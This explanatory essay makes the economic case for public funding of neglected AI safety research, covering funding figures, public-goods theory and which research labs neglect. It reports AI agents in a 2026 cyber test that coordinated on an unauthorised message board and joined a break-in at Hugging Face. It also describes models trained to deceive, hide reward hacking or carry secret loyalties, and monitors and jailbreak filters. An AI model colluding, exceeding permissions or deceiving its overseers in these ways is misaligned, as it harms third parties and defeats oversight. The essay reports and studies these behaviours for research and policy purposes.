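# The public-goods case for government funding of AI safety research that companies neglect

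## What is AI safety research, and who pays for it?

AI safety research is work that makes artificial intelligence less dangerous. Companies pay for much of it, since they build the systems and employ many of the people who understand them. Economists have long held that private firms spend too little on research when most of the benefit goes to other people. Proponents of public funding make the same public-goods argument about AI. They say some safety research helps everyone but earns its sponsor almost nothing, so taxpayers should pay for it.

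The companies in question are frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer a medical question and plan a chemistry experiment. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model, called parameters, until its outputs fit patterns in a vast body of text and other data. Training the largest models takes more computing power than universities can afford. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, fears that advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

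AI safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause large-scale harm. The harm might come from misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's network, from accidents, or from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Some work with a similar label falls outside this definition. For example, in October 2026 the British government announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The lab may well save lives, but it will do little to make AI itself safer.

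### What the researchers do

Much of the field's best-known work uses human feedback. After its first round of training, a language model can continue a text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. To address this, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI paid about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They then trained another model to predict the rankings and adjusted the language model to score well on those predictions. Human raters preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the older GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

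Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic broke the activity inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of patterns, many of which matched a concept a person would recognise. One pattern became active when a text or picture concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers raised its activity to ten times the normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also found patterns linked to deception and to insecure computer code, which are the most relevant to safety.

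Robustness research tests whether safeguards hold when somebody tries to break them. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic filtered both the questions a model receives and its answers, to block help with weapons. Of 10,000 machine-written attacks, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the filtered one. The filters raised computing costs by about 24%.

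Dangerous-capability testing measures how much harm a model could help someone do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, examines how much AI systems can help with cyber attacks, and it tests leading models before companies release them. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, testers must experiment with the software around a model to get its best performance. They must then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to tell whether it solved a task, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

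Multi-agent risk is the risk of harm from interactions between AI systems rather than from one system alone. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack, behaviour that a test of a single agent could not have revealed.

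### Better products, or only knowledge about risk

These projects differ greatly in their value to the company that might pay for them. Human feedback turned a text predictor into something customers would buy. It had a large product payoff, meaning the extra profit a company expects when safety research makes its product better, more trusted or easier to sell. A test of whether a model can help with cyber attacks provides information about risk but does not change the model, and a bad result may force the company to delay a release.

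Most research falls between those extremes. Anthropic's filters reduce the chance that its model helps somebody build a weapon, which any company would pay something to avoid, but they also make every answer more expensive. Interpretability research might one day let engineers find and repair faults quickly. That would be worth a lot to companies, but nobody can say when it will happen, and rivals can read the published papers in the meantime.

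The product payoff of the same research can also change. If large customers or regulators begin to demand the results of a safety test, a company that has them gains an advantage. A low payoff therefore reflects companies' incentives and doesn't mean the work is unimportant. IFP's staffing plan for an American testing centre, for example, assigns few people to measuring models' general abilities because industry already does this very well. It describes testing for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) and for resistance to attack as an open research problem that could absorb many more staff. High scores for general ability help to sell a model, which may explain part of the difference.

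### The sums

Companies, philanthropies and governments all pay for AI safety research. Companies probably pay the most, but outsiders cannot check, because no frontier lab publishes how much it spends on safety research each year. Even an honest internal figure would depend on what the lab counted as safety research, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

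Company contributions to public programmes sometimes have a published figure. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits, which are rights to use their models for free, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and because they support biosecurity, they are weak evidence of how much the companies spend on AI safety.

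There is no official total for philanthropic spending on AI safety, though individual grants are easier to track. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of the field. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to help investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This is a modelled projection for giving to all causes, and it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, but how much of the new wealth will reach safety research is uncertain.

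Governments publish the clearest figures. Britain's AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year on an undated web page. The money pays for more than 100 technical staff, and the institute also has over £15 million for grants to outside researchers, through schemes such as the Alignment Project, an international fund. AISI also advises ministers and tests models, so £66 million overstates what Britain spends on research itself, but the figure excludes AISI's priority access to public supercomputers.

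On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI, nearly twice its stated annual budget of £66 million. The announcement did not give the number of years the money covers, so the two figures can't be added together. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put the new funding at $161 million. It was part of a larger package in the Budget four days later, which Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, described as more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. AISI's share is about a sixth of that. The package also includes £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the country's computer systems and £60 million for a state fund that invests in AI companies.

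The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It had apparently changed its name again by November 2026, because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) refers to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The budget documents use the name CAISI.

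For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to the statement accompanying the law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. IFP puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million a year because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

The official request for fiscal 2027, in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, is $27 million, an increase of $16 million over the existing base of $11 million. Of the increase, $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5 million to research and published evaluations. With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four. Its stated aims include the worldwide adoption of American AI, so not all of the money would go to safety. Two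 NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), gave a slightly higher requested total of $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*.

The requested funding had not been approved by 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft. In June the House science committee had approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI through 2032. Obernolte, its sponsor, called that sum insufficient, proposed $100 million and then withdrew the proposal, conceding that nobody yet knew the right amount. Using staff and computing costs, IFP estimates that a minimal centre would need $26 million a year and one able to carry out all its assigned tasks would need $84 million.

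| Funder | Newest published sum | Date or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies: frontier labs | None for safety research | December 2026 | – |
| Philanthropies: Coefficient Giving | $36 million, one grant to Redwood Research; no official total for the field | Reported 4 September 2026 | Stan |
| Governments: United Kingdom, AISI | £66 million (about $89 million) | Per financial year; page undated | AI Security Institute |
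| Governments: United Kingdom, AISI, additional | £120 million ($161 million) | Announced 24 October 2026; no period given with the sum | HM Treasury |
| Governments: United States, CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Roll Call |
| Governments: United States, CAISI, requested | $27 million | Fiscal 2027 | NIST |

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in AISI's stated annual budget in about half a day and CAISI's 2026 appropriation in a little over an hour. Revenue is a poor guide to how much Anthropic could spend on safety, however, because it made an operating loss in the same quarter. There is also no published figure for its safety spending, so the gap between public and private effort remains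 unknown.

### What "neglected" means

Research is neglected, in the sense that matters for the argument, if it gets less money than its benefit to society justifies. A field that gets $100 million a year could be neglected if another $100 million would prevent a catastrophe, while a field that gets $1 million could already have all it can usefully spend. Showing neglect therefore requires comparing the value of additional research with its cost, which is much harder than adding up grants.

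The argument examined here is that frontier labs will pay for safety research that improves their products but will spend too little on safety research that improves no product and whose results anyone can use. Such results are a public good, meaning that one person can use them without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. They therefore benefit society more than any one company can profit from them. On this argument, governments should pay for the research that companies neglect, since governments can spread the cost over everyone who benefits.

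## Why would a company spend too little on safety research?

Economists worked out most of the answer decades before frontier labs existed. In 1954, Paul Samuelson described one property of a public good: one person's use "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. A few years later, Richard Musgrave added a second property, that the supplier cannot keep anyone from using the good. National defence is the textbook case. An army that protects Sally protects her neighbour Bob just as well, and it can't exclude him if he declines to pay, so Bob has a reason to let Sally pay.

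Knowledge is completely non-rival, since a theorem does not wear out when a second person uses it. It is non-excludable to varying degrees. A company can patent a result or keep it secret for a while, but staff leave for rivals, and rivals take products apart to see how they work.

### Why firms underfund basic research

Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow applied the argument to research. They asked whether private companies would pay for as much research as society wants. Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959.

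Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Information may be expensive to produce, but copying it costs almost nothing. Society would benefit most if every result were given away for the cost of sending it, but then no company could earn back what it had spent. If the company charges instead, its first customer can copy the information and undercut it. Even the first sale is hard, because buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it without paying.

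Patents solve part of this problem. Arrow imagined a laboratory that discovers, after elaborate tests, that a metal resists high heat. In principle, everyone who uses the metal for that reason owes the laboratory something. An inventor who hears of the discovery and tests a chemically related metal also owes it something, as do the people who benefit from that second discovery. No patent office could keep track of all these debts, so patent law covers only a narrow part of what an inventor finds out.

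Risk also discourages companies from funding research, because research often fails and they can't buy insurance against failure, which would remove much of their reason to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk across many small projects, though Arrow thought this an imperfect solution. He expected private companies to underinvest in research generally, and most of all in basic research, because it produces only material for further research. A company is likely to profit from such results only if it stops others from using them, which slows everyone else's research. Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that does not have to make a profit, would need to finance research.

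Nelson also thought that universities and public laboratories were generally better places for basic research than business laboratories, because they are used to publishing what they find. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of what he had written, but now thought it simplistic to explain university research as a way to correct a market failure, because universities have their own traditions and reasons for doing science. He also no longer believed that basic research proceeds without practical aims. At Bell Laboratories, for example, William Shockley's team built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and trying to explain why led Shockley to new physics and a Nobel Prize.

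Foundations and universities already pay for some AI safety research, so a gap in the labs' spending need not mean that total spending is too low. Much safety research also resembles Shockley's, in that engineers find that a model behaves oddly and want to know why. A company has its own reasons to fund that research, at least until the product works as intended.

The general presumption has still held up. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies study of government support for computing, reviewed serious theoretical objections to subsidising research but concluded from the evidence that markets alone would put too little money into new knowledge.

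### How far a company goes, and how far society would go

The argument fits into two short equations. Let *x* be the amount of research on some safety problem, and let MC(*x*) be the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit of research. Number everyone who benefits from 1 to *n*, with the company that might pay as number 1. MB₁(*x*) is the marginal benefit to the company, meaning what it gains from one more unit, MB₂(*x*) is the marginal benefit to the next beneficiary, and so on. A company that looks only at its own accounts keeps adding research until

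MB₁(*x*) = MC(*x*).

Society would want it to continue until

MB₁(*x*) + MB₂(*x*) + … + MBₙ(*x*) = MC(*x*).

Everyone can use the same research result at once, so its total benefit is the sum of the benefits to each person. A sandwich benefits only the person who eats it, so what that person will pay is a fair guide to whether anyone should make it.

Each extra pound spent on research usually brings less benefit than the last, so a company that keeps only part of the benefit stops spending sooner than society would want. The smaller its share, the sooner it stops. A company that keeps a tenth of the benefit stops when another £1 million of research would still bring £10 million to society as a whole.

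Many projects are all-or-nothing, so the comparison is between total benefit and total cost. Suppose a project costs 10 units and the public would gain 60. Whether firms would fund it depends on how much they would gain.

| Gain to the firms | Does one firm pay alone? | Would the firms pay together? | Net gain to society if the project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms gain 4 each | No, 4 is less than 10 | Yes, 12 is more than 10 | 62 |
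| Three firms gain 2 each | No, 2 is less than 10 | No, 6 is less than 10 | 56 |
| One firm gains 12 | Yes, 12 is more than 10 | No need | 62 |

If three firms each gain 4 from the research, their combined gain of 12 exceeds its cost, so each could pay a third and come out slightly ahead. Any two of them would gain only 8, which is less than the cost, so no firm can drop out and expect the others to carry on. An agreement is therefore plausible. But if a fourth firm would also gain 4, any three can cover the cost, and each firm would prefer to stay out and collect its 4 while the others pay.

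The temptation to let others pay can stop a project that would benefit everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150 to build. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Sally pays alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by refusing to pay, and the same is true for her, so neither pays and the station isn't built.

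Companies do sometimes cooperate on safety. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators realised that a failure at one plant would hurt them all, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, conducts research and collects best practices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) calls the result an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the operators acted only after an accident, and a federal regulator had the power to revoke their licences.

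When each firm gains only 2, the firms can't fund the project even by agreeing to share its cost. Together they would gain 6, which is 4 less than the project costs, although its value to society is more than six times its cost. Proponents of public funding have this case in mind. A government could pay the whole 10 and leave the public far better off. If it knew these figures and could make the firms contribute 6, it could pay only the remaining 4.

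The firm that gains 12 would pay for the research without help, so a grant of 10 would leave the amount of research unchanged and the firm 10 richer. A funding agency can't easily tell these cases apart, because the gains exist only in the firms' own forecasts, and a firm that stands to gain 12 has a strong incentive to claim it would gain only 2.

### Spillover, externality and racing

The benefit to rival firms is a spillover. Spillovers also occur in ordinary commercial research. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes how product improvements spread to other firms, which can "free-ride" on the discoveries. In the case where each firm gains 4, spillover is the only obstacle. If one firm could charge its two rivals 4 each for the result, it would gain 12 in total and would do the research.

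A lab can limit spillover by not publishing, but Arrow noted that the more successfully a firm keeps the value of information to itself, the less the rest of the world uses it. This is worse than usual for safety research, because a lab that hides a good safeguard leaves its rivals' models without one, and people outside those companies may be harmed as a result. The lab itself might also suffer. Trout suggests that AI companies, like nuclear operators, share a reputation, so a serious accident at one could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Each lab therefore has some reason to help the others, but also some reason to let them pay to protect that reputation.

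The 60 that goes to the public is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. When a factory pollutes the air, for example, its neighbours bear a cost that doesn't appear in the factory's accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists externalities among the market failures that make AI hard to govern. If someone uses an AI system to create sexual images of a person without her consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. Companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

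Even a monopolist with no rivals to copy its research would spend too little on safety if outsiders bore some of the damage its models did. Courts could reduce this problem by making a lab pay for that damage, but Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether current law suits AI, since developers, application builders and users all share responsibility. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so outsiders would bear most of the damage from a large enough disaster under any law.

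Racing, the pressure to release a model before a competitor does, raises the private cost of safety research. Take the firm that gains 12 from a project costing 10. Suppose the project also ties up engineers and computers for two months, during which customers worth 5 in profit go to a rival. The firm now compares 12 with 15 and drops the project. The project is still about as good for society, because the rival gains the 5 that the firm loses. If all the firms paused together, none would lose customers to another, but a firm that pauses first risks losing them.

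Bengio and colleagues write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages". Trout goes further and describes a race to the bottom on catastrophic risk. He cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. He adds that young companies with heavy losses worry more about falling behind this year than about a rare disaster. The reports, from 2024 and 2025, show what some companies did under competitive pressure, but not how much they would have spent on safety with less competition.

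Competition can encourage research. In Arrow's model, an inventor in a competitive industry has more to gain than a monopolist, because the monopolist's invention partly replaces profits it already earns. But competition encourages research that wins customers and discourages research whose main effect is to delay the sale.

A university can use a public grant to do research that benefits rival labs and the public, without anyone giving up a product launch. The grant does much less to reduce the pressure to race when a lab must decide whether to wait for a test result or install a safeguard that slows its product. Better and cheaper methods would make waiting less of a disadvantage, but the lab would still face competition.

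### Does safety research resemble basic science?

Arrow's argument is strongest for basic research, so it matters whether AI safety research is similar. Trout, who works at a company that insures AI systems, considers this question while arguing for compulsory insurance. He looks for spillovers, which economists find more often with intangible assets such as algorithms than with other assets, and for a large fixed cost at the start. A new method for detecting deception in a model costs the same to invent whether engineers use it on one model or a hundred, so a company that can spread the cost only over its own models has less reason to develop one.

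Trout finds that part of the field is unlike basic science. Companies have paid for years of small improvements to learning from human feedback and the methods that grew out of it, because their products depend on these methods. But he reports that many experts doubt such refinements will suffice for much more capable systems. Many want to rethink how developers build general-purpose AI, for instance by designing systems that can be mathematically proven safe. That would take exploration and breakthroughs, and any particular attempt might fail. Trout leaves open how much exploration and how much refinement the field will need, but he notes that the relevant sciences are young. For example, researchers have only recently begun serious work on AI control, which means getting useful work safely out of a model they do not trust.

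Trout strongly suspects that companies do too little exploratory safety research. This is a reasonable inference, but he does not measure how much safety research spills over or how much companies would pay for it if they could keep the results. The closest he comes is a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% of whom thought safety research should have more or much more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included biased AI, about as many wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that the catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. He may be right, but the respondents were judging priorities and did not have to consider what the extra money would achieve or what it could do elsewhere.

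Safety research also complicates the comparison with basic science in a way Arrow did not face, because it can make models more capable as well as safer. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this entanglement in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Entanglement gives a company more reason to do the research, since more capable models sell better, but less reason to share the results.

### Governments can wait for each other too

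Blomquist and colleagues focus mainly on countries. If Japanese researchers find a way to stop models from deceiving their users and publish it, a lab in California can use it the next day. People in Brazil are then safer without paying anything. A finance ministry might reasonably ask why its own taxpayers should pay first.

Suppose the public's 60 in the worked example consists of 30 countries gaining 2 each. No country would pay the 10 alone, although together they would gain six times the cost. If instead one large country gains 15 and the others share the remaining 45, the large country will pay for the whole project out of self-interest and the others will benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues call such a group "privileged", the economist Mancur Olson's term for a group in which some member has enough at stake to provide the good regardless of what the others do. They think great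 powers might contribute to AI safety in this way, for example by enforcing standards that mainly suit themselves.

So far, government spending does not follow the theory closely. The United States has most of the leading labs and a much larger economy than Britain, yet Congress set aside far less for the American testing centre in fiscal 2026 than the British institute says it receives each year. The comparison is rough because both governments also spend money outside these two bodies. Still, it suggests that Britain has motives besides its share of the safety benefit, such as gaining expertise and influence, or that the American government expects its companies to do the work.

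Britain has just under 1% of the world's people. If everyone alive benefited equally from a piece of research, Britain would gain more than it spent only when the worldwide benefit was more than a hundred times the cost. Proponents could answer that preventing a catastrophe might well be worth that much. Still, the requirement is demanding, which explains why people who make the public-goods argument so often end up asking for international funds.

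Countries race as well. Bengio and colleagues note that governments increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important, and that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its own developers if it thinks other countries are not doing the same. A government may also want to keep a safety method private if the method would improve a rival country's models. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food mostly began as national or regional responses to local problems and became international later. A government with its own reasons to act does not always have to wait for a treaty.

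### Safety often sells

The main objection to the public-goods argument is that customers want safe products. Nobody wants to buy an assistant that invents facts or deletes the wrong files, and companies compete to fix such faults. If safety is part of product quality, the market will supply it, and the public-goods argument applies only to whatever safety research the market leaves out, which may be little.

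*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) tests the reply with a mathematical model in which one company trains a language model and sells access to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with their customers. The chatbot saves money but occasionally does something harmful, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. More safety training makes such harm rarer.

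Events happen in a fixed order. The model's provider decides how much safety data to collect, *n*. It then bargains separately with each agency over the price of access. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add, *k*, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost per unit of output is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the safety penalty and β is the speed at which data reduce it. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general data carry over to one agency's business.

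The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and wins it customers from the others, and the agency ignores what the others lose. The provider, however, may spend too little, because its data help every agency but it earns only the part of that gain that it can bargain for. Suppose the agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider has half the bargaining power and ρ is one half. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider will collect about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies still add data of their own. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee.

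So a lab can underinvest even in safety that helps its sales. Tsoy considers subsidies as a remedy. In his model, subsidizing the provider doesn't raise the final level of safety while the agencies are still collecting data, because they cut back just enough to cancel out any extra help from the provider. Subsidizing the agencies does raise it during that period. Once the agencies have stopped collecting data, subsidizing the provider works.

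Tsoy deliberately simplifies the problem. He assumes a single provider, so labs don't race, and that provider suffers no direct loss of reputation when a chatbot misbehaves, although he reports that making it liable changes little. His measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. Most importantly, he excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that more data can predictably reduce. His equations are still suggestive for other harms, because the provider's only motive to spend on safety is that accidents cost its customers money. If customers bear no cost (*b* = 0), as when a harm falls entirely on strangers, the provider spends nothing on making the model safer than it already is.

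A better counterexample is the research that led to ChatGPT. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly choosing the better of two short clips. Concern about safety was a large part of their motive, since they wanted a way to give an AI system goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Five years later OpenAI used the same idea to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, one of the most successful consumer products ever made. Rivals read the papers, so the spillover was very large, but OpenAI still benefited enormously.

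This case is like the firm that gains 12. Spillover alone does not prove neglect, because a company still has reason to fund research when its own share of the benefit covers the cost. But the example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the early, uncertain work took place where quick profit mattered least. In 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit, and DeepMind, which Google owned, was a research laboratory with few products to sell. Commercial money arrived after people could see what the method was good for, which is consistent with Arrow's argument.

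A lab could have commercial reasons to withhold even a finished model. If it finds just before release that the model lies about its work or exceeds its permissions, it may lose less by shelving the model than by selling it, even with rivals close behind, because paying customers would soon discover the fault. But the lab could still have little reason to invent tests for dangers that no customer would notice, or to help a rival find the same fault.

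How much a company spends on a safety problem probably depends most on how easily buyers can see the improvement. Trout points out that anyone can look up how often a chatbot makes things up, because researchers publish rankings, and that a company that cured the problem would gain a substantial advantage. Competition should therefore push labs hard to improve everyday reliability, but it gives them less reason to prevent rare catastrophes. If a lab spent a year cutting from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand the chance that its model will help someone start an epidemic, the work would be extremely valuable, but its customers would notice no difference.

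## Which safety research do the labs neglect?

If labs spend least where customers cannot see the benefit, some fields of safety research should be much smaller than others. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for such fields in what the labs had published. They used earlier research agendas and expert advice to choose eleven approaches to building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident.

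They then collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if one of the companies linked to it on its own website, or if it was on a large preprint server, had a safety term in its title and had a first author who worked for one of the three. They found 80 papers and filed each under the approach it fitted best.

| Approach | Papers | Share | Forecast for the labs' effort |
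|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Lasting gap |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Lasting gap |
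| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Lasting gap |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% | Some increase |

Power-seeking is a system's tendency to gather money, computers or influence because they help with almost any goal. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a pathogen, from a model.

Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each approach, because they did not take a short list of papers as proof that the labs had no interest in a subject. They considered reputation (whether the work would attract customers and good staff, or prevent an embarrassing accident), regulation (whether it would help the company comply with present or future rules) and usefulness (whether it would improve the product). Together these come close to the product payoff. They left out the personal values of founders and staff because they expected profit to matter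 more as the stakes grew.

Training on human feedback helps a lab's reputation, legal position and product, because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult a user or produce something illegal, and much more helpful. Model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it, do badly on all three counts. News that a lab has built a deceptive model might frighten the public. Solid evidence that models can deceive might bring new rules, and after an accident it might help a court find the lab negligent, because the lab would have known of the danger. Studying a small, simple model also teaches a lab little about improving its best product.

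Companies neglect multi-agent safety for a different reason. If systems from several companies cause an accident together, it is hard to say whose fault it was, so each company has less reputation at stake and regulators struggle to write a rule. Delaney and colleagues expected both fields to remain neglected, along with safety by design, the search for kinds of AI that are safe because of how they are built.

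Safety evaluations may need outside money even though the labs publish a fair amount about them. A company that designs its own evaluations has a reason to make them easy to pass. Hiring an outside tester solves only part of the problem, because a tester who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. So Delaney and colleagues thought governments and philanthropists should consider supporting research on evaluations regardless of how much the companies did.

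The count's most serious weakness is that it leaves out unpublished work. Labs have reason to keep the details of their defences secret, since publishing them may help attackers get round them, and to hide from rivals any safety method that also makes models more capable. The labs may therefore do more robustness research than the 13% suggests.

The search missed published work too. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a short post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the search had missed about half of his company's interpretability output. Delaney replied that the missing papers had no search term in their titles and no link on the company's website. These criteria also partly explain the count of zero for multi-agent safety. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI systems cooperate, has none of the search terms in its name.

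With only 80 papers, one more or one fewer changes a share by over a percentage point. Delaney and colleagues also did not assess how promising each approach was, and they warned that their findings alone were not enough to decide where a funder should put money. They found fields with little published work and weak incentives, but whether those fields are neglected depends on what more research would achieve.

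### Models with planted flaws

AI researchers deliberately train flaws into models to study them, because the flaws that worry them most may appear only in systems more capable than today's. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals, such as mice, that biologists use when experiments on people would be too dangerous or difficult. Because the researchers know which flaw they planted, they can check whether a safety method finds or removes it. In January 2024, for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave maliciously in secret and found that the deception persisted after safety training.

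Anthropic has since used the method heavily. Rivoire, Jermyn and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model for anyone to study and reported that methods from the experiment had informed Anthropic's audits of its production models.

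In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) went further and released 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a particular country, and does not confess when asked directly. The researchers also built an AI investigator to examine the models. How often an audit succeeded depended a good deal on how they had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to catch than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour.

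At least seven entries on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* between March 2025 and March 2026 describe work with such models. The forecast of a lasting gap was therefore wrong about Anthropic, although Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic's researchers pioneered the method and might continue using it whatever the incentives. They did not foresee that the method would help a lab audit its own products, which gives a company a reason to pay for it. The blog covers only one company, however, and the original argument may still hold for labs less attached to the method.

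Research on controlling untrusted models grew faster still. In one method, a weaker but trusted model checks code written by the untrusted model for backdoors. Delaney and colleagues found no lab papers on control, but thought the labs would take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. Redwood Research did the early research with philanthropic grants. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of AISI, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that no developer had such defences in place when the institute began working on control. OpenAI and Anthropic have since installed monitors that review what their models have done.

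Here outsiders paid for the uncertain early stage and companies adopted the result, much as Arrow's account of basic research would suggest. The case also shows that labs can be about to enter a field in which they publish nothing. A funder who treats the gaps in the 2024 table as permanent would be wrong about control, and about model organisms at Anthropic.

### Safety by design

Engineers mostly judge whether a present-day model is safe by testing it for dangerous behaviour. Finding none is weak evidence of safety, because they cannot test every situation the model will meet, and a sufficiently capable model might behave well only during testing. Researchers in safety by design hope for stronger evidence. Some want to specify mathematically what a system must never do and then prove that it complies. Others work on agent foundations, which tries to define loose ideas such as "agency" and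 "optimisation" exactly. A few would model an AI system closely on the human brain, hoping to make its values more human.

Delaney and colleagues doubted that the labs would pursue any of this research for long. Any benefit is years away, regulators cannot require a breakthrough, and the first provably safe systems would probably be less capable than competing systems. Labs would also have to move away from deep learning, which all their products depend on, without a well-researched alternative.

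Two recent Anthropic projects come closest. In August 2025 the company's researchers described removing information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the text a model learns from. In July 2026 they described a way to confine knowledge with dangerous uses to particular parts of a model, so that engineers can switch those parts off. Both projects build in safety earlier in training than usual, but they still rely on deep learning and offer no proof that the finished system is safe, so the forecast has held so far.

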